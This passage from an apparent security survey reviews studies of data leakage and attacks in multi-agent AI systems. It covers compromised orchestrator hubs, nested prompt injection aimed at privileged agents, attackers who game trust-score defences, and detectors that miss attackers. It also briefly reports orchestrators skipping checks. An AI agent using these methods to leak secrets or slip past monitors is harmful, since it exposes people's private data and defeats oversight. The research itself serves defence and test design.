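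These proofs assume that labels are correct, nobody alters stored entries and the display is accurate. They do not cover whether the user decides well, and Jiang and colleagues state that a trusted value may be factually wrong. A confirmation also remains valid for later tasks and is not tied to a purpose or to the other values in the same call. Suppose the payroll manager confirms the director's salary for an email to the director's bank, and separately confirms a journalist's address for an invitation. The first property would still allow the agent to email the salary to the journalist later. Each value would have a valid confirmation, but nobody would have approved sending that salary to that address. Hardy's compiler similarly used a valid right for the wrong purpose.

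PerMIT also has a shared version, in which an entry becomes available without further checks after enough users or agents have endorsed it. Each identity may endorse an entry only once, so the safety bounds depend on how many identities an attacker can obtain, which is the problem Douceur described. The Lean proofs do not cover this version. In trials with up to 90 agents, no directly injected entry gained enough endorsements. But agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake about an entry, as Bara's agents did about the memos, and their endorsements would then be weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

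Protecting memory from false claims also differs from preventing it from leaking secrets. Louck's rule allows an action whenever its key value, such as the recipient, does not come from untrusted memory. It would allow the accidental leak in which P posts a salary that H supplied for a budget, because the salary came from a trusted database and the page is P's usual destination.

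## Measurements of leakage across different topologies

After an agent reveals a private fact, the agents that hear it may repeat it or leave it out, so how far it spreads depends partly on the topology. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a test called MAMA (Multi-Agent Memory Attack). In the test, a target agent holds private data, a second agent tries to obtain it, and the rest cooperate on a shared task. Liu and colleagues published the paper in July 2026, but the four models they tested date from 2024 and 2025.

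Each of MAMA's 25 tasks has a public question and a private document that only the target agent can see. The documents are synthetic and contain 104 private items. One document is an adoption certificate with a child's name, date of birth and identification number, and the public question asks what such a number is for. The agents can answer without the certificate, so every private item that reaches another agent is a leak.

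The agents first answer alone, then talk for up to ten rounds. In each round, every agent rewrites its answer after reading its own notes, its previous answer and the latest answers of the agents it is directly linked to. The notes stay private, so a fact moves at most one link per round, and only if each agent along the way repeats it in its answer.

The attacker's prompt describes a curious, helpful colleague who should gather every type of information mentioned in the task. Liu and colleagues also tried openly asking the agent to extract secrets, but the models often refused. The target's instructions are to cooperate and to be cautious with sensitive information. MAMA therefore measures how much a persistent colleague can learn, which may be less than a skilled attacker could.

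The leak rate is the share of the 104 items that a reader could recover from the attacker's last message. A program searches for exact matches, and a language model judges whether the message implies any of the remaining items. Items that the attacker received but did not repeat don't count, so the rates understate exposure.

### Leak rates by topology

Liu and colleagues tested groups of four, five and six agents in six topologies: a chain, a ring, a tree, a star, a complete graph, and a star with a ring, which is a star with added links between neighbouring outer agents. The table gives their results for six agents running Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024.

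| Topology | Leak rate (%) | Pairs of agents with a direct link |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 25.3 | 15 of 15 |
| Star with ring | 23.6 | 10 of 15 |
| Star | 23.2 | 5 of 15 |
| Ring | 17.0 | 6 of 15 |
| Tree | 15.1 | 5 of 15 |
| Chain | 13.0 | 5 of 15 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that dense topologies leak more than sparse ones, and that leakage rises when the attacker is close to the target or the target is central. They recommend sparse or hierarchical designs.

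The distance between attacker and target has the clearest effect. When the target sat at one end of the six-agent chain, Llama leaked 21.8 per cent of the items to an attacker one link away. The rate fell to 13.5 per cent at two links, 6.4 at three, 3.5 at four and 1.3 at five, roughly halving with each link. This pattern would be expected if each intermediate agent passed on about half of what it heard, but Liu and colleagues did not measure that directly. The five-link rate is based on only four leaked items in three runs.

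Distance also explains most of the differences between topologies. Averaged by distance, the published results show that Llama leaked 25 to 29 per cent of items to a directly linked attacker in all six topologies. It leaked 12 to 15 per cent at two links and 5 to 6 per cent at three. (For the tree, this assumes that Liu and colleagues numbered the agents level by level from the root.) The complete graph leaks the most because all its agents are one link apart, and the chain leaks the least because many of its agents are far apart.

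The same calculation casts doubt on whether centrality has an effect separate from that of distance. In the star, Llama leaked 30.8 per cent of items when the target was the hub and 26.0 per cent when the attacker was the hub. In a ring, where no agent is more central than another, it leaked 29.5 per cent when the attacker and target were neighbours. The hub seems to matter here because it is one link from every other agent.

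### How the average was calculated

The published rate for each topology is an average over the distinct placements of the target and the attacker. Liu and colleagues mostly left out placements that were equivalent by symmetry, which saved computing time, but they gave each remaining placement the same weight. This distorts the comparison between the star and the ring.

A six-agent star has three distinct placements: the target at the hub, the attacker at the hub, or both among the outer agents. Their rates were 30.8, 26.0 and 12.8 per cent, which average 23.2. But there are 30 ways to choose a target and an attacker from six agents. Five put the target at the hub, five put the attacker there, and 20 put both among the outer agents. Weighting by these numbers gives

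(5 × 30.8 + 5 × 26.0 + 20 × 12.8) / 30 = 18.0 per cent.

In the ring, the rates were 29.5 per cent for neighbours, 15.4 for agents two links apart and 6.1 for agents on opposite sides. Twelve of the 30 choices are neighbours, twelve are two links apart and six are opposite, so the weighted average is

(12 × 29.5 + 12 × 15.4 + 6 × 6.1) / 30 = 19.2 per cent.

The star's figure therefore falls from 23.2 to 18.0 per cent and the ring's rises from 17.0 to 19.2, which puts the ring above the star. The figure for the star with a ring falls slightly, to 22.4 per cent. The figures for the complete graph and the chain do not change because, within each topology, every measured placement represents the same number of choices.

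The 1.2-point gap in this recalculation is too small relative to the noise in the data to show that rings leak more than stars. All placements in a complete graph are equivalent, yet the three that Liu and colleagues measured with six agents gave leakage of 27.6, 22.4 and 26.0 per cent. In the five-agent chain, the two neighbours of the middle agent occupy symmetric positions, but Llama leaked 25.6 per cent of the items to one and 14.1 per cent to the other. With DeepSeek-V3.1, another of the four models, the star still leaks more than the ring after reweighting, at 16.5 against 12.9 per cent.

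Weighting by pairs also assumes that every agent is equally likely to hold the secret, and equally likely to seek it. A company usually knows which of its agents hold sensitive data. In the invented company, H and P are both outer agents of a star, so if they had no shared memory, the most relevant of these figures would be the 12.8 per cent for two outer agents.

A different problem with the tree results is that Liu and colleagues tested only a random sample of placements to save costs. With five agents, they tested six of the 20 possible placements. If they numbered the tree level by level, the sample contained all four placements where the agents were three links apart and none where they had a direct link. This probably explains why Llama's average was lowest for the five-agent tree, at 6.8 per cent. The six-agent sample was better balanced, and weighting its results by distance leaves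 the average at about 15.1 per cent.

Distance may explain another of the paper's findings, that larger groups leak slightly less. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because more agents check one another's work. Llama's average for the ring fell from 24.4 per cent with four agents to 17.0 with six, but the rate between neighbours hardly changed, from 30.1 to 29.5 per cent. The average fell mainly because only the six-agent ring has agents three links apart. In the complete graph, where distance cannot change, the average fell from 29.7 to 25.3 per cent, a smaller drop than the spread between its equivalent placements.

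### Differences between models

The complete graph leaked most at every group size with both Llama and DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini leaked only about 1 to 8 per cent of items on average, and the ranking of topologies was unstable for both. GPT-4o mini leaked most in the ring with four agents, the star with five and the tree with six, but never in the complete graph. With six agents, it leaked 5.3 per cent in the tree and 3.2 per cent in the star with a ring, the opposite of what one would expect from the paper's advice.

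Distance has a more consistent effect. The table shows the average leakage across all published placements in the six-agent chain, grouped by the number of links between target and attacker.

| Links apart | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 13.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
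| 5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

All four models leaked much less to distant agents than to neighbours, but only Llama's rate roughly halved with each link. DeepSeek's rate halved only over the whole length of the chain and barely changed between one link and two. The evidence therefore supports separating sensitive agents from risky ones more strongly than it supports choosing a particular topology, but the benefit of one extra link depends on the model.

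### What leaks, and when

In MAMA, most of the leakage happened in the first two or three rounds, and the leakage rate was barely rising by the fourth. This is partly a result of the design, since a fact takes one round to cross each link and most pairs of agents are no more than three links apart. A limit of five rounds would therefore prevent little leakage.

Ogundoyin and Ikram found a similar pattern in conversations of twenty scripted turns. Of 311 first disclosures in messages, outputs, logs and files, 188 came in the first three turns. But 69 came after the tenth, so a long conversation still added some risk.

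Leakage also depended on the kind of information. Dates and times leaked most in MAMA, followed by locations, contact details and organisations' reference numbers. Names leaked much less, and regulated identifiers such as Social Security and credit card numbers almost never did. This order was the same in every topology tested. Liu and colleagues think safety training leads models to protect obvious identifiers, while dates and places seem like harmless background.

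Ogundoyin and Ikram report a similar pattern for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a much newer model. In a hierarchy of seven agents, it passed structured data such as Social Security numbers, salaries and account numbers to unauthorised agents in less than 4 per cent of cases. The rate was 36 per cent for internal notes and 64 per cent for criminal history. A filter that recognises only number formats would therefore miss most of what such a model leaks.

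The low rates for identifiers are weak evidence that identifiers are safe, because MAMA's attacker asks general questions. The text planted in OMNI-LEAK contained an explicit demand for Social Security numbers, and several models sent them.

### Newer models and larger groups

Ogundoyin and Ikram's study is the closest to a replication of MAMA on newer models, although it has no attacker who asks for the data. They took scenarios written for two agents, added agents that had no permission to see a particular private value, and counted how often the value reached at least one of them. They emphasise that this rate rises from 0 to 52 per cent in richer topologies, but it is 0 by definition in the two-agent version, which has no added agents.

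Their comparison of larger groups is more informative. It used Qwen3-32B, an open model, and the LangGraph framework. The value reached an added agent in 35 per cent of scenarios in a seven-agent star, 44 per cent in a complete graph and 50 per cent in a hierarchy. The hierarchy's having the highest rate is surprising because MAMA's trees leaked less than its stars and complete graphs with most models. The number of agents made no clear difference in the complete graph, where the rate was between 44 and 46 per cent with four, seven and ten agents.

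The ranking did not hold for other models. Across the topologies with added agents, the rates were 57 to 66 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 21 to 24 for Llama 3.3 70B and 9 to 12 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Switching from GPT-5 mini to Gemini 3.7 Flash would reduce this kind of exposure far more than rearranging the agents. The ranking also changed with the framework. When Qwen3-32B ran in AutoGen, the hierarchy's rate was only 25 per cent, and complete graphs leaked most, at up to 38 per cent.

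In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) adapted MAMA to a much larger group of agents. Their film recommender has one agent for each of 100 viewers and one for each film, all running on Qwen3-235B. They planted private details in viewers' agents and made a quarter of all agents attackers. Leakage again rose quickly and then levelled off. The plateau was much higher when each viewer's agent dealt with two films per turn instead of one, but adding a third film only made the early rise faster.

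This supports MAMA's finding that more contact increases leakage and suggests that the effect may soon level off. But changing the number of films also changed the task, from rating one film to choosing between two or ranking three. Hu and colleagues used one dataset and did not test whether the differences hold over repeated runs.

Topology may matter less for models that resist attacks well, such as GPT-4o in MAMA, because their failure rates are already low. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often groups of agents completed harmful tasks, rather than how often they leaked data. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of the tasks in any topology, while Qwen3-VL completed 37 per cent in a star and 26 to 35 per cent in the others.

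### When agents share state

MAMA gave each agent its own memory, so it did not test a common store such as M. This is a serious limitation because any agent can read a fact in M without another agent repeating it.

Ogundoyin and Ikram provide indirect evidence that distance between agents no longer protects a private value when the agents share state. They divided the runs of their seven-agent hierarchy by whether the agent that first read the value had a direct link to any of the added agents. In AutoGen, where agents pass messages to one another, the value reached an added agent in 34 per cent of runs with a direct link and 2.8 per cent of runs where it had to go through another agent first. In LangGraph, which keeps a shared state that later agents can read, the rates were 56 per cent with a direct link and 60 per cent without one.

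The contrast is large and fits MAMA's results, but the two frameworks differ in more than memory. Ogundoyin and Ikram acknowledge that the way each one schedules its agents may also have contributed.

With shared state, a longer chain can even increase the risk. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, studied a pipeline of agents that all add to a common context, so each agent reads everything the earlier ones wrote. If later agent *j* reveals a secret with probability *p*ⱼ, and the agents act independently, the chance that at least one of them reveals it is

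1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ).

Suppose each later agent that reads the shared context independently has a 30 per cent chance of revealing the secret. With one such agent, the risk of a leak is 30 per cent. With three, it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. Adding agents to the shared context therefore raises the risk, whereas adding agents between the target and the attacker in MAMA's chain lowers it, because each one may fail to pass the secret on.

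Tapwal and colleagues report that leakage rose with each agent they added, from one to four. In the four-agent pipeline, 71 per cent of their 2,000 adversarial tasks leaked a secret such as a password or an access key. Their formal definition counts a leak only if the secret appears in the last agent's output, while the formula counts a leak by any later agent. The formula therefore illustrates how the risk could grow but does not fully explain the measured rates.

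Agents can also share key-value caches, the internal data a model builds up as it reads, instead of text. In *LCGuard* (2026), an attack on such a system succeeded 88.0 per cent of the time when the agents worked in sequence and 89.1 per cent when they formed a hierarchy. *LCGuard* attributes the difference to points in the hierarchy where information collects, but such a small gap suggests that the layout hardly mattered.

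In the invented company, M would probably remove much of the protection that H and P get from being two links apart. None of these studies tests this directly by comparing how much private data leaks from the same group of agents with and without a common store.

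## What a compromised hub can do

In the invented company's organisation chart, O sits between H and P, which are two links apart. That distance protects a salary only while O behaves properly. An attacker who takes over O, or any other hub, can read and rewrite what passes between the other agents and give them instructions that they act on.

### O's three powers

O can read whatever the specialists report. This gives O little extra access while all four agents share M. But if the company splits M into separate compartments, O becomes the only agent whose compromise exposes everything the others have reported. O can't open the salary database or post to the public page, so an attacker who could only read O's messages would need another way to get the data out.

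Rewriting messages gives the attacker more power. If S accurately describes a ticket as a stranger's request, O can tell H it came from the finance team. O can also leave out any warning S adds. OMNI-LEAK's orchestrator was misled into passing on a planted request, but a compromised one can choose the wording most likely to work. With a shared M, H could at least compare O's version with S's original note, but separate compartments prevent this.

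O's instructions are the most dangerous of the three. O complies with the company's separation-of-duties rule, but it assigns tasks to both H, which may read salaries, and P, which may publish. A compromised O can ask H for the finance director's salary "for the budget" and then tell P to include the figure in a post. H and P both become confused deputies, though neither breaks the rule. Separating the clerk who raises payments from the clerk who approves them would fail in the same way if both did whatever the same manager told them.

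The attacker can compromise O without replacing its software or standing instructions. *INFA-Guard* (2026), a defence for groups of agents, distinguishes attacking agents from infected ones, which start out benign but pass on harmful material after receiving it. An infected O has the same powers as an attacking one, but the attacker can direct them only through the text that O happens to read.

### Moving the attacker to the hub

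Most experiments on hubs measure how false beliefs spread. *NetSafe* (2024), an early example, studied misinformation in agent groups with different topologies. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) places it among studies of why some groups fail locally while others fail as a whole.

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) made one of six agents an attacker and varied its position. The agents answered multiple-choice questions, 100 on common sense and 100 on which software tool suits a request, and then discussed their answers for ten rounds. The attacker's prompt contained a wrong answer and an instruction to keep defending it. The other five agents received no warning. Abedini and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B.

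The attack success rate was how often a benign agent that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one, counting only questions that all the benign agents got right when there was no attacker. It averaged 0.65 with the attacker at the hub of a star, 0.33 in a complete graph and 0.24 with the attacker at one of the star's outer agents, or leaves. The models differed widely in how susceptible they were, but the three setups ranked in the same order for each.

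These figures measure the takeover of opinions, not disclosure. No agent in the experiment held a secret or could send anything to an outsider. Estimating a disclosure rate from 0.65 would require knowing how often an agent that accepts a false claim, such as "the board has approved this", then releases the data, and how often the data reaches an outsider. It would also require assuming that agents with real tools and permissions give way as easily as agents answering a quiz. The estimate could also be too low, because a compromised hub can collect secrets from honest reports without changing any agent's opinion.

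The hub in this experiment is also weaker than an orchestrator because it has no authority to assign tasks. It only takes part in a discussion, and its advantage is that it isolates the other agents by being their only contact. A leaf never hears that four other agents disagree with the attacker, so the attacker does not need several agents repeating a false claim to make it look corroborated. The experiment does not show how much the authority to assign tasks would add to the attacker's influence.

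### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Abedini and colleagues explain the order with a model of opinion change that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990 to describe groups of people. In each round, agent *i* updates its belief *b*ᵢ by the rule

*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = γᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢ*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*).

Here *s*ᵢ is the agent's prior belief, before any discussion, and γᵢ is its stubbornness, the weight it always gives to that prior. The number αᵢ is how much of its current belief it keeps from one round to the next. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of its attention it gives to neighbour *j*, and these shares add up to 1.

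In this example, one of six agents is the attacker, and *b* is an agent's belief that the attacker's answer is right. The attacker is fully stubborn, so its *b* stays at 1. The five benign agents have a prior of 0, a stubbornness of 0.2 and no retention, and they give all their neighbours equal attention. In each round, a benign agent's *b* is therefore 0.8 times the average *b* of its neighbours.

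If the attacker is the hub, each leaf gets input only from the attacker, so the leaf's belief rises to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 in the first round and stays there.

In a complete graph, each benign agent hears the attacker and four other benign agents. When their shared belief *x* stops changing,

*x* = 0.8 × (1 + 4*x*) / 5, so *x* = 0.16 / 0.36 ≈ 0.44.

If the attacker is a leaf, the benign hub hears the attacker and four benign leaves, and those leaves hear only the hub. Writing *h* for the hub's belief and *l* for the leaves',

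*l* = 0.8*h* and *h* = 0.8 × (1 + 4*l*) / 5, so *h* = 0.16 / 0.488 ≈ 0.33 and *l* ≈ 0.26.

| Attacker's position | Benign agents' final belief in the example | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Complete graph | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.33 (hub), 0.26 (leaves) | 0.24 |

The order matches the experiment, but the two columns measure different things. The experiment counted agents that had switched to the wrong answer, whereas an agent with a belief of 0.44 in the wrong answer could still prefer the right one. The levels in the example depend on the chosen stubbornness of 0.2, but Abedini and colleagues prove that the order holds for any moderate stubbornness, as long as the benign agents give the attacker the same weight in each position. If the benign agents have no stubbornness, the attacker takes over completely from any position, though it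 takes longer from a leaf.

The model's fit to the agents' reported beliefs is better evidence for it than the matching order. The agents argued in ordinary language and reported their beliefs as probabilities, without using the rule to calculate anything. Abedini and colleagues fitted the rule to those reports afterwards. When they fitted it to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it accounted for 77 to 97 per cent of the variation, depending on the language model and the question set.

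Adding honest agents helps least when the attacker is the hub. With twenty benign agents instead of five, the belief in the complete graph falls from 0.44 to 0.17, because nineteen honest neighbours now dilute the attacker's influence. In the star, it stays at 0.80 because each new leaf still receives messages only from the attacker. A company therefore can't dilute a compromised O's influence by adding more specialists for it to direct. In the experiments, going from four agents to eight generally reduced attack success but did not remove the hub's advantage.

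### Trust scores for agents

A system's owner can also weaken an attacker by reducing *w*, the attention that other agents give it. In Abedini and colleagues' trust-adaptive defence, the owner compares each agent's initial answers with known correct ones. The owner then attaches a trust score to each agent's messages and instructs the others to follow high-scoring agents.

The tests covered three versions. The warm-up version sets the scores from ten practice questions and then freezes them. The sparse version has no practice questions but updates the scores on a random fifth of the real ones. The combined version uses both the practice questions and the later updates. The tests also included an adaptive attacker, which answers the practice questions correctly to earn trust and then starts to mislead. The table shows attack success averaged over the three positions.

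| Model | No defence | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Combined, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Trust scores usually worked well against an attacker that misleads from the start. Abedini and colleagues describe the drop in vulnerability as consistent across models, but the sparse version made MiniMax-M2.5 more vulnerable. Against the adaptive attacker, frozen scores were much worse than no defence because they led the other agents to believe it. Updating the scores regularly undid much of this harm, but three of the five models still did worse than with no trust scores.

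The undefended rates in this table are lower than those in the main experiment partly because Abedini and colleagues tested the defence only with benign agents of medium stubbornness and persuasiveness, while the main experiment also included more compliant ones.

The paper gives only averages over the three positions, so these figures don't show whether trust scores help against a compromised hub. Its theory suggests they would not. A leaf's only neighbour is the hub, and attention shares add up to 1, so the leaf gives the hub all its attention however low the hub's score. In practice, a language model might keep its own answer because of the low score, but in the paper's theory that would count as greater stubbornness. Stubbornness also has a drawback, because the company can't get any work done unless O's specialists accept most of what O tells them.

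The scores are also based on correct answers, which are a poor test of whether an agent can be trusted with secrets. A compromised O could prepare every budget correctly for months and still misuse its position once.

### Attacks that pass through an honest hub

An attacker can also exploit a hub without controlling it. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, planted text in web pages and files for an exposed agent to read. The text contained nested instructions, with one layer for each agent on the route to a privileged agent. This agent could run commands and communicated only with other agents. They counted an attack as successful if the privileged agent carried out the planted instruction. Half of the tests used harmless but irrelevant commands and half used damaging ones, such as deleting files, so the success rates do not measure disclosure either.

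Liang and colleagues tested three frameworks with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Their published success rates, averaged over frameworks, models and goals, are 64 per cent in a star, 61 in a tree, 57 in a ring, 54 in a chain and 51 in a mesh (a network with many cross-links). They think hubs relay instructions with less loss, while longer routes give agents more chances to reword or filter them. The choice of model mattered slightly more than topology, with averages ranging from 50 per cent for GPT-4o to 66 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

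The star network that Liang and colleagues tested probably had extra links, since they describe several routes between two outer agents and a plain star has only one. Their mesh was not a complete graph, because the shortest route from the exposed agent to the privileged one crossed three links. The results therefore support the idea that central relays help an attack spread, but they don't repeat the comparison Abedini and colleagues made.

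The attack also depends on knowing the layout. Liang and colleagues obtained it by sending the system ordinary requests with an attached survey that asked each agent to add its name, role and instructions. When they skipped this step and sent the planted text in every direction, the success rate for damaging commands in one star fell from 54 to 6 per cent. An outsider would find the survey harder to run on O, which takes requests only from staff.

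A hub also decides which agent receives each part of a task. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attack that combines a trigger phrase in the user's request with a hidden template in one compromised specialist. Each looks harmless alone, and the attack works only if an uncompromised orchestrator sends the phrase to that specialist. In tests on three small open models, without tuning the attack, no topology was consistently the most vulnerable. Against Gemma-2B, the attack succeeded most often in a branching network without loops, at 40 per cent, but against Mistral-7B it succeeded only 10 per cent of the time in that network and 40 per cent in a star or chain.

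After Arif and colleagues tuned the attack, average success across the topologies rose from 23–33 per cent to 60–65 per cent. Some of that gain comes from tuning a bias that makes the orchestrator more likely to send the phrase to the compromised agent, although they state that the attacker cannot change the routing mechanism. An attacker who controlled the orchestrator could send the phrase to that agent every time. Success meant only that the specialist produced a marker string, which again is not a disclosure.

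### The hub as a checkpoint

A serious argument for hubs is that if every message passes through one agent, a company can check them all in one place. Splitting M would make O such a hub.

Some results support this. Liang and colleagues built a prototype defence that scores how far the system should trust each agent and restricts the permissions of those with low scores. In tests with one framework and GPT-4o, it reduced attack success in the star topology from 55.0 to 4.1 per cent. The star went from the most vulnerable of the five topologies to the second safest, after the mesh. The reported block rate of 95.9 per cent for the star includes the 45 per cent of attacks that would have failed without the defence. The defence stopped about 93 per cent of the attacks that would have succeeded.

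*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on normal conversations only, so it needs no examples of attacks. The detector compares each agent's message with those of its neighbours and of the whole group, then cuts the links of the agents that differ most. In one test, attackers used prompt injection to spread wrong answers to common-sense questions among agents running GPT-4o mini. After three rounds without the detector, the star topology had the highest attack success rate of the four tested, at 50 per cent. The detector reduced this to 22 per cent, the lowest rate among the four defended topologies.

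The detector also distinguished attacked agents from normal ones more reliably in the star than in the other topologies for five of the six kinds of attack tested. But the defended star had the lowest attack success only in that one test. The conditions also favoured the detector, because every test had exactly three compromised agents and it always flagged three. When it used a fixed threshold instead, attack success in the same star was 27 per cent. Miao and colleagues do not give separate results for a compromised hub.

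In one reported false alarm, an attacked outer agent sent a benign hub a wrong answer, and the detector flagged the hub. Cutting the hub's outgoing links still stopped the attack, because the outer agents had no other way to reach one another. One case doesn't establish a false-alarm rate, and whether the flag was a mistake depends on what the detector should look for. *INFA-Guard* distinguishes attackers from the agents they infect, and a hub that repeats an attacker's answer would count as infected.

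The checkpoint can also stop the whole group from working, because O can't assign any tasks once a company cuts O's outgoing links. An attacker who could provoke false alarms could use them to shut the system down. Miao and colleagues found that the detector can miss attackers who stay on topic and sound reasonable, so a compromised O might get a confidential salary from H by asking for it to complete a budget.

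Timing matters more for secrets than for wrong answers, because a group can correct a wrong answer in a later round, but the company can't take back a salary that P has already published. *SAIGuard* (2026) argues that most defences judge an agent only after it has produced output, when the damage may already be irreversible. It therefore simulates how a message would spread before letting it through.

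The argument for a checkpoint also assumes that the hub checks. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that orchestrators accepted a single agent's result without cross-checking it in 78 of the traces examined (53.1 per cent). The category may be broader than this description, because in the trace the paper quotes, the orchestrator skipped its planned searches and answered from memory. That is a different failure, but it is also a concern in an agent that is supposed to verify what passes through it.

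Even a careful orchestrator can't check itself, because an attacker who compromises O also compromises any check that O performs. The company would have to check O's links with separate software that O cannot alter. A simple program between O and P could compare each outgoing task with the salary records and block any exact match, whatever instructions O had received. The program would miss a paraphrase such as "well paid by the standards of the industry". It would also be useless while all four agents share M, because P could bypass O through M.

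## How to test whether topology causes the leak

To show that topology causes a leak, a tester has to change only the links between agents and keep everything else the same, including the models, the tasks and the number of messages. Otherwise, a chain of agents might leak less than a star because of one of those other differences. Each of the main tests meets part of this requirement.

| Test | What it varies | Where it looks for the secret | Shared store? |
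|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI-LEAK | Model, attack text, number of agents | Where the attacker can read it | No |
| AgentLeak | Model, field of work, strength of attacker | Final output, messages, shared memory | Yes, always |
| MAMA | Model, topology, group size, placement | The attacker's last message | No |

OMNI-LEAK changes the number of agents, but every version with an orchestrator and several specialists is a star. When Naik and colleagues added a report agent and a calendar agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash's leak rate fell by more than half with the schema unknown, while GPT-4.1's showed no consistent change. Group size can therefore matter even when the topology stays the same. AgentLeak examines the system's internals, but always with the same pair of agents. MAMA changes the links between agents, but its agents keep private notes. None of the three changes the links between agents that share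 a store while tracking one secret from its source to an outsider.

Ogundoyin and Ikram come closest to testing this. They ran the same 485 scenarios in six layouts and logged seven channels, including shared memory. The layout strongly affected how often a value reached the added agents, but the share of scenarios with a leak in any channel stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 per cent. Measuring only whether anything leaked would therefore have shown almost no effect.

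Their figures are inconsistent, and they don't explain why. They report that the value reached at least one unauthorised recipient in 84 to 86 per cent of scenarios, but by their definitions each of those cases should also count as a leak in some channel. They also never removed the shared memory while keeping everything else the same.

### Rewiring the invented company

The company's four agents and its store, M, are enough to run the missing experiment. The tester plants a different secret at each of the five nodes, such as a salary of 83,417 at H and a customer's claim number at S. If 83,417 appears on the public page, it came from H, and the logs show how it got there. Each node should hold the same mix of amounts, dates and short descriptions, because dates leaked far more than identity numbers in MAMA. Otherwise a node might seem leaky only because its secret was a type that leaks easily.

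The tester varies each agent's list of contacts and keeps the model, task, tools and the rest of the standing instructions fixed. The number of messages is harder to fix. In MAMA, every agent reads all its neighbours' answers in each round, so a six-agent chain has 10 deliveries per round and a six-agent complete graph has 30. The complete graph might leak more simply because its agents read more. Capping the total number of deliveries would isolate the effect of who is linked to whom. But a company that adds links will usually get more messages too, so the tester should also run the experiment without the cap.

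Four distinct agents can form 12 chains, 3 rings, 4 stars and 1 complete graph. Testing these 20 arrangements with and without M gives 40 conditions, which is few enough to test them all. The tester should publish the leak rate for each condition, then weight the arrangements by how likely a company is to build them. A star with O at the hub should get much more weight than one with P there. Equal weights distorted MAMA's comparison of stars and rings.

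### Following each secret

A message log alone would miss transfers through M. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence against poisoned memory, therefore tracks every operation that writes, retrieves, promotes, reuses or updates a memory item. The resulting path can connect two agents that never exchange a message. *MAP-Graph* (2026) stores each entry with its owner, its permitted readers, and references to its sources and parent entries. A tester could use these fields to trace a salary in a merged summary back to H's original note.

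Taint tracking does something similar for ordinary software. It marks data where it enters a program and follows it to the operations where it could do harm. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which adapts this to agents by auditing their logs after a run. It looks for copied content, influence on an agent's decisions, and information that an agent stored and used later. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes several such systems, most of which follow untrusted text towards risky actions. In its experiment, the company needs to trace the stranger's ticket inwards in this way, and also trace the salary outwards.

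When agents share key-value caches instead of text, a tester has no text to search for leaks and has to measure how much private information an attacker could reconstruct from the caches, as *LCGuard* does.

The tester should score exposure and disclosure separately to estimate probabilities that the permission graph lacks, such as how often P publishes a salary it has read in M.

The test should also measure task success, because a group of agents can keep secrets by failing to pass on anything. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's AutoGen runs, agents failed to relay messages in 12.2 per cent of cases in the seven-agent star and 8.5 per cent in the hierarchy. Complete graphs had no such failures because they needed no relays. Some of the protection that distance between agents seems to give may come from these failures, which a company would not want to rely on.

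### Removing one link

After measuring the full system, the tester removes one link, or M, and repeats the same runs. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this method to find out which links help a group complete its task. It blocks the messages on one link, keeps the agents, prompts and other links unchanged, and runs the task again. The same procedure would work with leakage as the outcome:

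effect of a link = leak rate with the link − leak rate without it.

Removing links one at a time can be misleading when a secret has several routes. Suppose the salary can reach the page through M or through O's instructions to P, and each route independently leaks it in 90 per cent of runs. With both open, the salary leaks in 99 per cent of runs. Closing either one lowers the rate by only 9 points, so a tester might conclude that neither matters much, but closing both would stop the leak. The experiment needs a condition with both routes closed.

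Removing M also takes away the agents' notes, which could change their work in other ways. A fairer comparison would give each agent a private memory of the same size, so that the only difference is whether other agents can read it.

Some outputs will differ between runs even when the topology stays the same. With a fixed seed and the least random setting, Ogundoyin and Ikram got identical text in only 84 per cent of events when they repeated runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures changes in a model's behaviour, uses two safeguards that would suit this experiment. The first is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. Here, the tester could run one topology twice. The second is a positive control, a known change that the method should detect. For this, the tester could order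 an agent to publish its secret.

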